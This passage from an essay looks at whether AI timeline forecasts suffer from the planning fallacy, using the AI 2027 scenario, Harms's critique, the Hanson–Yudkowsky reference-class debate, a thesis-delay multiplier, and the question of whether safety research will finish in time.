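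However, Todd's comparison doesn't test whether being an outsider caused the error. In Study 5, students and observers predicted the same 41 completion times, but company leaders and superforecasters were often answering different questions. The leaders also differ from the superforecasters in many other ways, such as knowing about unreleased models and having money at stake. The forecasts Todd compares also all cover the same 18 months, so one unexpected speed-up could have made every cautious forecaster wrong.

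Working in AI doesn't always make people too optimistic, either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' forecasts may have been too late because most of them were predicting other people's work.

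### Scenarios in which too little goes wrong

*AI 2027* is a detailed story, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote it one period at a time, with each period following from the last, then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published a few days later, Max Harms argued that this method invites the planning fallacy. He was giving his own opinion rather than speaking for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He says that anyone who has built a bike shed or a piece of software knows how much reality can differ from a plan made of the most plausible next steps.

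A story built this way can be more likely than any other single story and still be unlikely to come true. If ten steps each had an independent 90% chance of going as described, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten did. Steps can also go faster than described, so this alone doesn't show that events will move more slowly than the story. Harms adds that delays can be bigger than speed-ups. A hardware breakthrough might bring AI forward somewhat, but a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could delay it by much more. This is why he thought that in the most likely single story humans would lose control around the end of 2027, while his median was around 2030 or 2031.

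Harms says the authors knew this, and they later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. He was more worried that readers would treat the story as a prediction of exactly what would happen, then say it was too fast once some unlikely event had delayed things.

Strictly speaking, *AI 2027* could not commit the planning fallacy, because it predicts other people's work. But it does take the inside view. The best evidence for Harms's worry is the finding by Newby-Clark and colleagues that students' "realistic" scenarios contained almost no problems. But those students took pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting for someone else, which is the kind of prediction *AI 2027* makes.

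The thesis students' errors skewed towards delay, as Harms expects for AI, but a student who expects to submit in five weeks can be at most five weeks early. Advanced AI has more room to arrive earlier than expected, because AI can speed up the research that improves it.

So far, progress has been a little slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

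The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. They had lengthened by the start of 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had again become slightly shorter.

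The biggest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their main reason was a METR report, from which they estimated that progress at Anthropic was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

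The new forecast may still prove wrong, since nobody has built such a system. But the 1.7-fold speed-up is a large surprise in the direction where Harms thought there was less room for surprises.

An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also counts against the claim that such stories run too fast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Most of the delays that Harms listed were political, so a scenario can be right about the technology and still miss the events most likely to delay it.

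### Which past cases is AI like?

The usual remedy for a plan that assumes too few setbacks is the outside view, which requires a suitable set of similar past cases to predict from. A university has records of many earlier theses, and it is clear when a student has submitted one, but there is no comparable set of earlier AGIs.

Robin Hanson, an economist, used a much broader reference class in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). He treated the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier cases of enormous acceleration in economic growth. If the next change followed the same pattern, he argued, the world economy might double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. Hanson was wary of people who claim that their own case is an exception, because planners who ignore the outside view usually claim the same.

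Yudkowsky replied in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) with an imaginary dialogue in which Plato defends his argument that the living come from the dead, just as waking comes from sleep, by calling it the outside view. Yudkowsky argued that a resemblance between two things is a poor guide unless similar causes produce them. The outside view works for students' homework because each new assignment is much like the previous ones. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he added that people who disagree about AI can each choose a different reference class, and that calling one of them "the outside view" just ends the discussion.

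Hanson's warning is fair, since the students in the 1994 studies also found reasons to dismiss their past delays. But Yudkowsky is right that the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. The AI forecasts of the 1960s suggest that today's are too early, while those of the past two years suggest that they are too late. Hanson's own reference class points to sudden acceleration. None of this supports a general rule that AI will arrive later than forecast.

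### Multiplying a forecast by 1.64

Harms appeals to the planning fallacy and to people's experience of building things, not to the thesis figures. Muehlhauser, Todd and the AI Futures Project argue from the record of AI. Yudkowsky gives the thesis figures in his 2008 chapter but doesn't apply them to the arrival of AI.

Someone who did might reason as follows. An executive expects AGI in two years. The thesis students took 55.5 / 33.9, or 1.64, times as long as they expected, so AGI will take 2 × 1.64, or about 3.3 years. The two predictions are at least comparable in one respect, because the students were also predicting the time they had left. But the calculation depends on assumptions that the study does not supply:

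- Delays grow in proportion to the time predicted. The students' averages fit a fixed delay of 21.6 days equally well, which would turn two years into two years and three weeks.
- Theses provide the right ratio. Other tasks in the same article gave ratios from 1.18 to 1.84, which would turn two years into anything from 2.4 to 3.7.
- The executive gave an honest best estimate. A date meant to attract investors would need a different correction, and so would the most likely year in a lopsided forecast.
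- The executive has not already allowed for delays. If they have, multiplying counts the same delays twice.
- The project has a clear end and will reach it. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and the 1.64 leaves out the four students who had not submitted when the records stopped.
- Work continues at a pace that the project itself doesn't change. A half-finished thesis can't write its second half, but AI is already speeding up AI research.

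The multiplier also does badly on past forecasts. Multiplying the 16 years in Good's 1962 guess by 1.64 would have moved his date from 1978 to 1988, which was still far too early. For the AI researchers surveyed in 2024, the same correction would have moved the date for solving a major mathematics problem from 2054 to about 2072, but AI seems to have needed less than two years.

### Will safety research finish in time?

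The thesis study is more relevant to safety research, because safety researchers often predict when they will finish their own work. John Wentworth, who works on aligning AI with human values, gave his research programme better than even odds of succeeding in time in *The Plan* (2021). That post links to Yudkowsky's post on the planning fallacy. If researchers like Wentworth are as optimistic as the students, their work will take longer than they expect.

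Whether that increases the danger depends on when AI arrives. Suppose researchers expect to finish a safety method in 18 months, and a company expects to take 24 months to build the system that needs it. If only the safety work takes 1.64 times as long as expected, it will be ready after about 29 months, five months too late. If both projects overrun by the same ratio, the system will arrive after about 39 months, and the safety researchers will have ten months to spare instead of six.

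Applying the planning fallacy to safety researchers but not to AI companies would be inconsistent, so the argument needs a reason to expect safety work to slip more than AI development does. Competition is one possible reason. When several companies are trying to build the same kind of system, it arrives as soon as the fastest succeeds, even if all the others are late. A safety method has to be ready for whichever company succeeds first.

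Safety researchers could also run out of time even if they keep to their schedule, because AI could arrive sooner than they expected. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align the AI researchers they expect in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown. They base this warning on how fast AI is advancing and how far alignment research has got, not on the planning fallacy.
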